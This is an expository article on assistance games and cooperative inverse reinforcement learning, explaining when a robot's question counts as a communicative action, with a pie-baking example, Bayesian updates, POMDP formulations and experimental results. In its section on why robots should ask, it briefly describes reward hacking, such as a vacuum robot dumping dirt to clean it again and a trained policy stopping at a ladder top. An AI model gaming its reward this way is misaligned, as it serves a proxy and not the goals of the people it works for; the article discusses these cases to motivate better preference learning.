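# Communicative actions in assistance games: how a robot can ask about an unknown reward

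## A robot that does not know what its human wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without fully knowing what the person wants. Its two players are a human and a robot, which can be any artificial assistant, with or without a body. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences at the start, but the robot can improve its chances of acting well by watching the human, studying the surroundings, or asking. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study how a machine could serve a goal that nobody has fully specified for it.

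In such a model, a question changes nothing in the world and earns no reward by itself, so its value must come from how the answer changes the robot's later actions.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, provides the standard illustration. As Shah retold it on the podcast TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who might want apple, blueberry or cherry. She is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her. It could guess, but it may well guess wrong.

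### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a task like this one as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each moment the world is in some state s, which covers everything that matters for what happens next, including whether there is a crust on the counter, what is in it and whether Alice is home. The robot picks an action a, such as making a crust, adding a filling or waiting. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows, and a reward function assigns a number to what the robot did. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

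A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation the robot may meet. "If there is no crust, make one; if there is an empty crust, fill it with apple" is part of a policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a pie worth 10 that reaches the table two steps from now counts for 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 1 delay costs nothing, and the sums for Alice's pie take that simpler course.

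In an ordinary MDP, the robot knows the reward function from the start, but in an assistance game it knows only the function's form, R(s, a; θ), and not the value of the reward parameter θ. Θ is the set of values the robot considers possible. For the pie, Θ contains apple, blueberry and cherry, and the reward is 10 if the robot serves Alice the filling specified by θ and 0 if it serves another. The parameter stays fixed as the state changes. For example, making a crust changes the kitchen but not Alice's taste.

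Θ can contain infinitely many values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that makes office supplies for a person whose preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1. A batch of p paperclips and q staples brings a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. In larger problems, θ can be a long vector, such as the parameters of a neural network (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning* lecture notes).

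### Belief and Bayes' rule

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over Θ. Shah's pie example gives no numbers, so suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry. It may have formed this prior, or belief before any new evidence, by baking for many other people. An apple pie then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, compared with 3 for blueberry and 2 for cherry. Without asking, the robot bakes apple and expects a reward of 5, whereas a robot that knew θ would get 10 every time.

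In some problems, the robot can hedge. The office-supplies robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If it thinks that θ = 0 and θ = 1 are equally likely, making 90 paperclips earns an average reward of 45, while making 50 of each earns 50 whichever value is true. Alice's robot can't hedge because it must choose one filling, and apple is the wrong one half the time.

Bayes' rule tells the robot how to revise its belief when it observes something. For an observation o,

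new b(θ) = P(o | θ) · b(θ) ÷ Σ P(o | θ′) · b(θ′),

where the sum runs over every θ′ in Θ. In words: multiply the old probability of each value by the chance of seeing o if that value were the true one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose Alice left a box of blueberries on the counter that morning, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted a blueberry pie and 0.2 if she wanted either of the others. Multiplying the robot's earlier belief in each pie by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for apple, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for blueberry and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for cherry. Dividing each product by their total, 0.38, gives a new belief of about 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. The robot would now bake blueberry and expect a reward of 6.3.

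This result depends on the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If Alice eats blueberries for breakfast and would have left them out with probability 0.5 whatever pie she had in mind, the berries are no evidence about the pie, and the same calculation returns the prior. On an ordinary day the counter is bare, and the belief stays at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### Planning with a hidden parameter

A decision problem in which part of the state is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot can see the counter and can tell whether Alice is home, but it cannot see θ. It therefore cannot distinguish the three POMDP states in which the crust is ready and Alice is at the office, one for each filling she might want. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this structure as a set of ordinary MDPs with the same visible states, one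 for each goal the person might have. The assistant starts in one of them at random and cannot observe which.

In such a problem, the robot cannot observe part of the state, so its policy has to use the history of its observations, because something Alice did an hour ago may still be evidence about θ. The belief summarizes that history in a few numbers, so the policy can be a rule that maps the visible state and the belief to an action. For example, when a crust is ready, the robot adds cherries if cherry has probability 1, and perhaps waits if the belief is still at the prior.

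In an assistance game, a robot can plan around knowledge that it does not yet have. In Shah's example, all three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust first, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants, and adds that filling. The robot can settle on this plan without knowing which filling Alice will choose.

The robot doesn't need a separate reward for learning what the human wants. It gets 10 for the right pie and nothing for an accurate belief, but an accurate belief leads to more of the right pies, so the shared reward already gives it a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as a key property of their model. Some experimental evidence also supports it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) describes work by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks that learned to solve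 an assistance game developed information seeking and question answering on their own.

### Where the framework comes from

The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Fern and colleagues presented a first version of their "assistant POMDP", a model in which the user's goal is the hidden state. The user might be a cook with a certain dish in mind, or someone looking for a certain folder on a computer. The model treats this person as part of the environment, so the assistant takes their habits as given and works around them. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player, reasoning that someone who shares a reward with a learning robot has an incentive to teach it. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The name "assistance game" came later, according to the 2020 progress report of CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.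 Many papers treat the two names as equivalent, though Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP that CIRL is strictly the simplest case within a broader class. In 2020, Shah and colleagues explained why they preferred these models to reward learning, in which one module estimates what the human wants and a separate one acts on the estimate. Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that the general idea was not new to that paper, and that its contribution was to explain what the existing models were good for. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, apply the same kind of model to recommendation engines and other everyday software.

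### Why ask?

A designer can give a robot the correct reward function for chess, where Van Roy assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else, but doing so for a household is harder. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which a program learns a policy from rewards, treats the reward function as a specification of the best behaviour in every circumstance that could arise. Shah observed on TalkRL that no designer has thought about every circumstance, and whatever the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward. A robot with a reward for cleaning and no penalty for breakages is therefore indifferent to breakages. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from this worry. The rewards a designer does include can also lead to unwanted behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum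 robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Getting the reward nearly right is not always enough either. Van Roy gives a small example in which a machine can collect a large prize M only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. After collecting the prize, the machine spends a long time in a state with zero reward. Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the prize. If M is large and the zero-reward period is long enough, the policy that maximises the written reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there for ever. Under the true reward, this policy receives −1 at every step, which is the worst that any policy in the example can do.

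The robot's other option is to watch the human. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly the best way to obtain that reward. Often this is all a robot needs. If Alice starts to gather ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl without asking. It can even learn something from an empty room. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot that finds a fragile vase intact on a table has some evidence that somebody wants it intact. Such evidence is especially useful for learning what the robot should leave alone, which is what people forget to include in a written reward.

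The robot cannot tell which pie filling Alice wants tonight. She is at the office, so there is no behaviour to watch, and a tidy kitchen is equally likely whichever pie she wants. Her face when she cuts the pie would be excellent evidence about θ, but by then the pie is baked. Fern and colleagues constructed problems in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end, when the assistant can no longer use the knowledge. They regard these problems as pathological compared with the ones real assistants are likely to meet. That seems fair for whole tasks, but evidence fairly often comes too late for a single choice that the robot cannot undo.

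Even plentiful and timely behaviour can fit more than one reward function. The breakfast blueberries are a mild example, and Van Roy gives a more striking one from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers showed people pairs of short clips of play, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function to the choices. They then trained a policy on this reward, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. In Van Roy's interpretation, people chose clips based on where the play was heading, but the fitted reward function assigned value to the top of the ladder itself, which was also consistent with their choices.

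Efficient behaviour also tends to be a poor lesson for a robot that learns by watching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee quickly and well does not show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine that the robot might instead ask what the button with the puffy steam symbol is for. Standard IRL does not allow such a question, because its robot only observes.

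Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. Van Roy suggests that the story could have ended well if the genie had checked, before doing much damage, whether the wish extended to food. But this would have helped only if the genie was uncertain about what Midas wanted. A genie that gave the literal wish a probability of 1 could not have learned from the king's reply, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

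## What makes an action communicative

Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper has a technical term for actions like the robot's question to Alice: they are "communicative". Shah told TalkRL that the word means roughly what one would expect. Two conditions express the idea that such an action matters only through its answer. Let ∅ be the null action, in which the robot does nothing for one time step, and let h be whatever the human does during that step. A robot action q is communicative if, for all states s and s′, every h and every θ in Θ,

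(1) T(s′ | s, h, q) = T(s′ | s, h, ∅), and

(2) R(s, h, q; θ) = R(s, h, ∅; θ).

The transition and reward functions now take h as an argument because Alice may be acting at the same time as the robot. Under condition 1, the world changes just as it would have if the robot had waited, and under condition 2, the reward for the step is also the same.

The baseline is waiting, and the world can change while the robot waits. If a pie in the oven has a 10% chance of burning during a minute in which the robot waits, it must have the same chance during a minute in which the robot asks a question. Condition 1 must hold in all states. A question spoken aloud is harmless in an empty kitchen, but it may wake a baby sleeping nearby, so it fails condition 1 in that state. A cheerful progress report that pleases some people and irritates others fails condition 2, because its effect on the reward depends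 on θ.

Condition 1 also depends on what counts as part of the state s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) splits the state into the external world, such as a room or a code base, and the conversation history. It likewise splits actions into external actions and messages. Condition 1 has to apply to the external world alone, because every message lengthens the history, and no question could meet the condition if the history counted as part of s.

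The null action trivially meets both conditions, as does speech addressed to no one, because neither condition involves information. For an action to be a query, the human's reply must also depend on θ. If Alice would answer "apple" whatever she wanted, her answer would not change the robot's belief. The dependence comes from Alice's policy, since she knows θ, hears the question and chooses a reply. Her choice enters the transition function separately, as h, so a question can change what she does next without breaking condition 1.

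*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) calls its game communicative because the human's actions do not affect the transitions. Those actions do not change the reward at that step either, since it depends only on the current state. The human does nothing until a random time, which the robot cannot influence, and then communicates the complete reward function in a single turn. The paper's example is an empty restaurant, which cannot ask for an order early and so has to prepare for a range of likely orders until a customer walks in and names one. A game can therefore be communicative in this sense even if the robot has no way to query the human.

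### Other actions that inform

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "communicative actions" even more broadly, for behaviour that either player chooses partly to inform the other. In their office-supplies example, the human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would earn her 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and making one item of each kind would earn her 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it makes 90 more, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making one of each, because the 4.1 she gains on the robot's turn outweighs the 0.02 she loses on her own.

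If the human makes two staples and the robot then makes 90, the total reward is 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each item and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is 51. These rewards are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human does best to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone who considered only her own turn would do so only at exactly 0.5. Her choice gives the robot information about θ, but it also adds two items to the stock and earns a reward, so it fails both conditions for a communicative action and counts as a physical one.

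Physical actions can even carry a full code. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human plays an agreed sequence of ordinary moves to signal that a message is coming, then uses further moves to specify a new policy for the assistant. With four moves available to each player, there are 4⁴ = 256 such policies, and four moves are enough to specify one. The players are not playing well during these rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count them as lost to coordination. A question that met the two conditions would avoid that loss.

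Sensing is harder to separate from asking. Turning a camera to the shelf to check for cherries changes nothing and earns no reward, so it meets both conditions. But what the robot observes depends on the shelf, not on Alice's reply. The observation may still be evidence about θ, as the box of blueberries on the counter was, but only because someone's preferences shaped the state earlier. Sensing and asking also compete for the robot's time. *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark in which a robot has to work out which object a person means, proposes letting the robot ask about one attribute of the object at a time, and notes that such questions would need balancing against attempts in the environment. If the attribute doesn't matter to the person, the simulated reply is "either is fine".

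A robot can also talk to a person for reasons other than learning θ. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) describes robots that can ask a teammate which landmark or frame of reference a message referred to, using the person as a source of information about the world. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues study a robot that chooses among physical actions, commands to the human, and statements that inform the human. Such a statement can be useful because of what the person learns from it, even if the robot learns nothing.

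Game theorists use an older term, cheap talk, for messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses a typical model, in which each player first sends a cooperative signal or stays silent, then decides whether to cooperate or defect. The signal is non-binding and sending it doesn't reduce the player's payoff, much as the two conditions require. A player can therefore signal cooperation and then defect whatever the other player does. In an assistance game, by contrast, Alice and the robot receive the same reward, so she gains nothing by sending it after the wrong pie, and the robot can treat her answer as evidence without first considering whether she has a motive to lie.

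A robot's request for a demonstration, such as "Show me how you make coffee", meets both conditions because it moves nothing by itself. But Alice answers by making coffee, which uses up beans and leaves a full pot on the hot plate. The two conditions don't account for these effects because they hold h fixed. To exclude this case, we have to apply the same conditions to the human's reply, which must leave the transitions and the reward the same as her null action would. "Apple, please" meets this requirement if speaking doesn't reduce the reward, but demonstrations and obeyed commands do not.

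### Hard cases

A question that takes up a time step breaks neither condition, because the null action also takes up a time step. Discounting can still make the delay a large loss compared with acting at once, but the definition compares asking with waiting. Some models remove the delay. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot can stop at any state and ask an expert to choose between two possible moves, and the query is instantaneous. If the null action is also instantaneous, a question that takes a minute does break condition 1, because the pie in the oven has baked for another minute.

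If a question annoys Alice only until she has answered it, it breaks condition 2, because that step earns less than a quiet one. How a question is received can depend on the setting. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), which models how people choose between acting and asking, points out that a question that ignores an instruction may come across as a challenge to it. Questions can also have lasting effects. Unhelkar, Li and Shah warn in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* that unchecked communication can overload a person's attention and harm both performance and trust. If Alice trusts the robot less tomorrow, or burns the pie because the robot distracted her, the world has changed and condition 1 fails.

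Then there is the question that puts an idea in her head. Alice wanted apple until the robot asked, "Or would you prefer rhubarb?" The model has no direct way to describe this, because θ is fixed by assumption. A modeller can treat her passing fancy as part of the state, in which case the question breaks condition 1, or can let θ itself change, in which case the trouble lies in an assumption that both conditions take for granted. Questions can alter her beliefs as well as her wishes. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) separates informative questions, which teach the robot the most, from revealing ones, which show the human what the robot has already learned, and warns that the informative kind may mislead her. A robot that asks only about pies may leave Alice thinking that it has forgotten the salad. If her beliefs belong to the state, that is a breach of condition 1 too. (Whether the wording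 of a question can also distort the answer is a matter for the later discussion of assumptions.)

An exchange about permission can change the state as well as provide evidence about θ. "May I use the last of the butter?" is an ordinary query if the robot only wants to know whether Alice minds, and her "yes" is then evidence about θ. But if the butter is in a locked drawer that opens only when she agrees, the request itself still meets condition 1, while her answer breaks it by changing what the robot can do next. The same holds if Alice cares about being consulted. Using the butter with her consent then earns more reward than using it without, even if she would have agreed anyway. The state therefore has to include whether she has agreed, and the exchange changes it when she says yes.

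The last case is an act the robot performs expecting to be corrected. For example, it starts to fill the crust with apple while Alice watches, and relies on her to object. This can be an excellent way to learn θ, but it breaks condition 1 as soon as the apple is in the crust, and usually condition 2 as well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define a separate value of information for such acts, based on what the assistant can do after the correction. They found that when corrections were easy to make, asking first was often no better than acting and being corrected.

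Their model also distinguishes communicative actions from speech. Many of the assistants they consider only produce text. When asked an ambiguous question, such an assistant can reply "Which year do you mean?" or simply give the answer for 2024. Neither reply moves anything in the external world, but the second fails condition 2 because it can complete the task and earn its reward, or leave the user with a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore list "verbal actions" separately from questions.

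### Putting the cost back

Taken strictly, the definition leaves few real questions standing, since most of them take somebody a little effort to read and answer. The usual repair is to keep the reward for the task free of these costs and subtract them separately. Condition 2 then becomes

R(s, h, q; θ) = R(s, h, ∅; θ) − C(q),

where C(q) is the price of the question. If asking Alice costs 1, the right pie after a question brings 9 instead of 10. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the whole shared reward in this form, as a goal reward G minus a cost C. The goal reward depends on the user's intent and arrives only at the end of the interaction. The cost covers reading a question, writing an answer and receiving a wrong action, and the user can set it.

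The definition now keeps condition 1 in full and condition 2 only for the task reward. This preserves the main idea that, apart from a known penalty for asking, everything a question contributes comes through its answer. The penalty must be the same for every θ. If the robot doesn't know how much Alice hates interruptions, her dislike is one more unknown part of her preferences, and the robot can no longer subtract a known number. It can average the penalty over its belief, but the question is then an ordinary action with an uncertain reward.

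A penalty cannot represent a breach of condition 1, because it is applied once and a changed state persists. *Act or Clarify?* makes a related distinction between an overly long answer, which wastes time, and breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible. A penalty that rises with each question is easier to handle. The robot has to count its questions, but it can keep the count in the conversation history, separate from the external world.

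A cost term alone does not make an action communicative, either. In *Where Do You Mean?*, each robot compares physical moves, messages, queries and silence on a single scale, subtracting a cost from each. The model compares a message with silence, the baseline of the two conditions, but compares a query with the best physical action available at that moment. The second comparison accounts for the delay that the definition leaves out.

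Some researchers penalize questions without adding a separate term. *PACT* (2026) scores a household assistant by the sum of its assistance scores, each between 0 and 1, divided by T + K, where T is the number of steps and K the number of questions. Each question therefore counts as an extra step with a score of zero. If an assistant averages 0.8 over ten steps, one question raises the divisor to 11, so the total has to rise from 8 to 8.8 to keep the same average. For an assistant that averages 0.3, the total only has to rise from 3 to 3.3. A question must add at least the assistant's own average score to the total to avoid lowering the result, so an assistant that already does well is penalized more for asking. This is reasonable if the question displaces useful work, but less so if the problem is that Alice is tired of answering.

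### Questions without words

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) ran experiments without communicative actions. Two neural networks, an assistant and a "principal" that stood in for the human, moved around a small grid. They could step in four directions or stay put, but had no channel for messages. The grid held objects of two classes, and only the principal was told which class to collect. Whenever either network entered a cell with an object, both received +1 if the object belonged to the right class and −1 if it did not. A game lasted ten steps. Woodward and colleagues trained the two networks together, with no reward for informing or for learning, and repeated the training ten times for each experiment. In the fourth experiment, ten people took the principal's place after the training.

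| Experiment | Conditions | Joint reward | Part due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 5 × 5 grid, 10 objects, full view | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 1B | As 1A, but each move by the principal costs 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 grid, 10 objects around the edge, each player sees one cell in every direction | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Tiny L-shaped grid, 1 object, one-cell view, each move by the principal costs 0.1, assistant knows the class in half the games | 0.4 | 0.5 |
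| 4 | 5 × 5 grid, 10 objects, players see images, human principal | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The first experiment showed that the assistant could learn from movement alone. A principal without an assistant earned 4.0 in version 1A and only 1.2 in version 1B, where its moves carried a high penalty. With an assistant that knew the right class from the start, the joint reward was 4.9 in 1A and 4.0 in 1B. In 1B the principal mostly gave a brief hint and left the collecting to the assistant, which could also learn from the principal staying still. The hint depended on the assistant's memory, and the reward in 1B fell to 2.0 when the assistant had none.

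In the second experiment, the assistant could not see the principal from a distance. It learned to seek information by walking alongside the principal until the principal did something that revealed the class. The assistant then collected on its own.

In the third, the assistant learned to ask and the principal learned to answer. The assistant already knew the class in half the games, so the principal could not tell whether a hint was worth the penalty for moving, and training discouraged it from volunteering hints. An assistant that didn't know the class learned to step into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one step closer only if the assistant should collect it. The scores fit this reading. If the object belongs to the right class half the time, an assistant that learned nothing from the principal would average at most 0.25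 per game, all from games in which it already knew the class. The trained assistants earned 0.5, and the principal's moves reduced the pair's score by about 0.1.

Neither the question nor the answer was communicative under the two conditions. The assistant's step changed the assistant's position, and the principal's reply changed the principal's position and reduced the reward. Agents can evidently develop something that works as a question when every available action is physical. The setting was very favourable, though. It had only eight possible games, the same ones in training and testing, and Woodward and colleagues had designed it to see whether questions could emerge.

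People in the human trials played only the collecting game, not the one with questions. They scored 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant gain, but in 12% of games the assistant inferred the wrong class from the person's movements. Excluding those games, people did as well as the artificial principals. The networks had also learned conventions specific to each trained pair. In the second experiment, for example, each pair tended to open with a step in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs, so an assistant from one pair worked less well with the principal from another.

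## The formal models: a game for two and a decision problem for one

In Woodward and colleagues' experiments, each assistant trained with its own principal, so each learned a policy suited to the other's. A formal model can likewise treat the human as a second player and look for the best pair of policies, which makes the problem a game. Or it can treat the human's policy as a fixed part of the environment and look for the robot's best response to it, which is a decision problem for one agent.

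### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, which is a list of the parts that specify it:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

| Part | Meaning | In the pie example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | Whether there is a crust, what is in it, where Alice is |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions of the human and of the robot | Alice names a filling or stays silent; the robot makes a crust, adds a filling, asks or waits |
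| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | An empty crust plus "add apple" gives an apple pie |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter | Apple, blueberry, cherry |
| R | Shared reward, given the state, both actions and θ | 10 for the right pie, 0 for a wrong one |
| P₀ | Joint probability of the first state and θ | No crust, Alice at the office; 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the fillings |
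| γ | Discount factor | 1 |

The game begins with the first state and θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees both, while the robot sees only the state. Both players know P₀, so Alice knows what the robot believes about θ before it has any evidence. At every step, both players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees the other's action, the reward R(s, h, a; θ) is added to their shared total, and T determines the next state. A policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, because otherwise the robot could learn what Alice likes by serving a pie and observing the reward.

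The order of moves affects when Alice can answer the robot's question. If both players move simultaneously, Alice has already chosen her action when the robot asks, so she answers on the next step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a version in which the human moves first and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. In Fern and colleagues' model, the two players alternate. In all three versions, if Alice's policy depends only on s and θ, she can respond to a question only if s contains it, which is a practical reason to keep a conversation history in the state.

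The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the human follows πᴴ and the robot follows πᴿ:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ].

The expectation is over the draw from P₀, the transitions and any randomness in the policies. An optimal solution is a pair with the highest J. There may be several, and players who cannot consult each other may fail by following different ones. Suppose Alice says one of three words and the robot then adds one of three fillings. She has 3³ = 27 ways to match words to wishes, and the robot has 27 ways to match fillings to words, which makes 729 pairs. Six of them always produce the right pie. Ordinary English is one, and a code in which "apple" means cherry, "cherry" means blueberry and "blueberry" means apple is another. But if Alice speaks English and the robot uses that code, every pie is wrong.

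Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at that pair. A common language largely solves this problem for Alice and her robot, but it helps less when the human communicates through gestures or ordinary moves, whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.

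### Fixing the human's policy

Suppose we have a model of how Alice behaves, πᴴ(h | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state for each thing she might want. Only the robot's policy remains to be chosen, and the game becomes an assistance problem. Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this an assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero*. Constructing it takes four steps.

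First, the POMDP adds θ to the state, which becomes the pair (s, θ). The robot can see s but not θ, and θ never changes.

Second, Alice becomes part of the environment. The robot does not control her action, so the probability of the next state is an average over what she might do:

P(s′ | s, θ, a) = Σₕ πᴴ(h | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, h, a).

The expected reward r(s, θ, a) is the same kind of average, taken over R(s, h, a; θ).

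Third, her actions become observations. After each step the robot sees h and s′, and Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = πᴴ(h | s, θ) · b(θ) ÷ Σ πᴴ(h | s, θ′) · b(θ′),

where the sum runs over Θ. The transition probability T(s′ | s, h, a) is the same for every θ, so it cancels. Once the robot has seen what Alice did, the new state tells it nothing more about what she wants. (Fern and colleagues allow transitions to depend on the goal, and then the term stays in.)

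Fourth, the belief replaces the history. Each update needs only the previous belief and the latest observation, so two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief call for the same action. The robot's problem then has a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(s, b) = maxₐ { Σ b(θ) · r(s, θ, a) + γ Σ P(h, s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) }.

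The left-hand sum is the reward the robot expects now. The right-hand sum averages over everything the robot might observe next, using the belief b′ that each observation would produce.

Given the two conditions for a communicative action, a query differs from waiting in this equation only through b′. If asking has a higher value than waiting, the extra value must come from the beliefs that follow the reply.

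### The pie as a POMDP

The visible part of Alice's kitchen has 20 states, which combine the condition of the crust (missing, empty, or filled with apple, blueberry or cherry), Alice's location (office or home), and whether a question is waiting for an answer. θ has three possible values, so the POMDP has 60 states. The robot has six actions: make the crust, add one of three fillings, ask, and wait. Suppose Alice's policy is to name the filling she wants if she is at home and a question is waiting, and otherwise to say nothing. On this evening, she wants cherry and gets home during the second step.

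| Step | Crust | Alice | Question waiting | Robot | Alice's reply | Belief afterwards (apple, blueberry, cherry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Office | No | Makes crust | None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 2 | Empty | Office | No | Waits | None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 3 | Empty | Home | No | Asks | None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 4 | Empty | Home | Yes | Waits | "Cherry" | 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | Empty | Home | No | Adds cherry | None | 0, 0, 1 |

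From step 3 to the start of step 5, the crust stays empty and Alice stays at home. The robot asks its question, which changes the conversation, and Alice's reply changes the robot's belief about which pie she wants. Her silence in the first three steps doesn't change that belief, because under her policy she would have been silent whichever pie she wanted.

If she had wanted apple, the first three rows would be identical and the robot would have added apple in the fifth. One policy covers all three evenings. At step 3, adding apple at once has an expected reward of 5, and asking leads to a reward of 10 whatever the answer is. Even with γ = 0.9, the two-step delay only lowers that 10 to 8.1.

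### What the models assume about the human

The older approach treats the person's policy as fixed. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP is the tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, where G is a finite set of goals, A and A′ are the action sets of the person and the assistant, and I_S and I_G give the probabilities of the initial state and the goal. The person's policy π is part of the problem's definition, just as the transition function T is. It depends only on the current state and the goal, and it need not be a good policy. In practice the assistant has to estimate π. Fern and colleagues' assistant starts by assuming that the person is close to rational, then corrects its estimate as it observes their actions.

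In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human chooses her policy knowing that the robot will learn from it. This is more realistic for someone who wants the robot to succeed, but it demands more of her, since she has to anticipate how the robot will interpret her actions.

Fern and colleagues noted that an assistant might have actions that only gather information, such as asking a question. They did not include any in their experiments, but they believed a small amount of look-ahead search would be enough to handle such actions. Macindoe's (2013) doctoral thesis on AI "sidekicks" extended this line of models to information gathering and communication.

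Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's oracular POMDPs make the strongest assumption about whoever answers. By giving up some reward, the robot can have an oracle reveal the hidden state. The robot doesn't have to estimate the oracle's policy or interpret an ambiguous reply, so it only has to decide when the knowledge is worth the lost reward. In the table above, Alice is such an oracle, but only when she is at home. Her case is also easier in one respect, because θ is fixed and one truthful answer lasts for the whole problem, whereas the robot may have to ask again if a hidden state changes.

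### Why these problems are hard to solve

A plan for a POMDP must specify an action for every sequence of observations. If Alice can do ten distinguishable things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after twenty steps. Beliefs compress these histories, but they form a continuum, because any three non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are a possible belief about the pie. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

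Fern and colleagues proved that assistance is no easier than an ordinary POMDP in the worst case, even though the only hidden thing is a goal that never changes. This remains true when every action has a certain outcome. That restriction makes ordinary POMDPs easier (they become NP-complete), but in a hidden-goal MDP the person's unpredictable choices can still introduce randomness.

The proof turns the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true into an assistance problem. The formula has several clauses, and its variables alternate between "for every value" and "for some value". The person secretly picks one clause at random as the goal, then sets the "for every" variables by tossing coins. The assistant sets the "for some" variables, and the reward is 1 if the chosen clause is true. The assistant can be certain of earning 1 exactly when the whole formula is true, so a fast method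 for solving assistance problems would also decide such formulas quickly. These are the pathological problems mentioned earlier, in which the person's behaviour reveals the goal too late.

Fern and colleagues also looked for a class of problems in which simple methods work. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant offers help with one action before each of the person's moves, for example by opening one of several doors. If the person considers that action good for their goal, they take it and earn a bonus of 1. If not, they carry on as they would have alone, without penalty.

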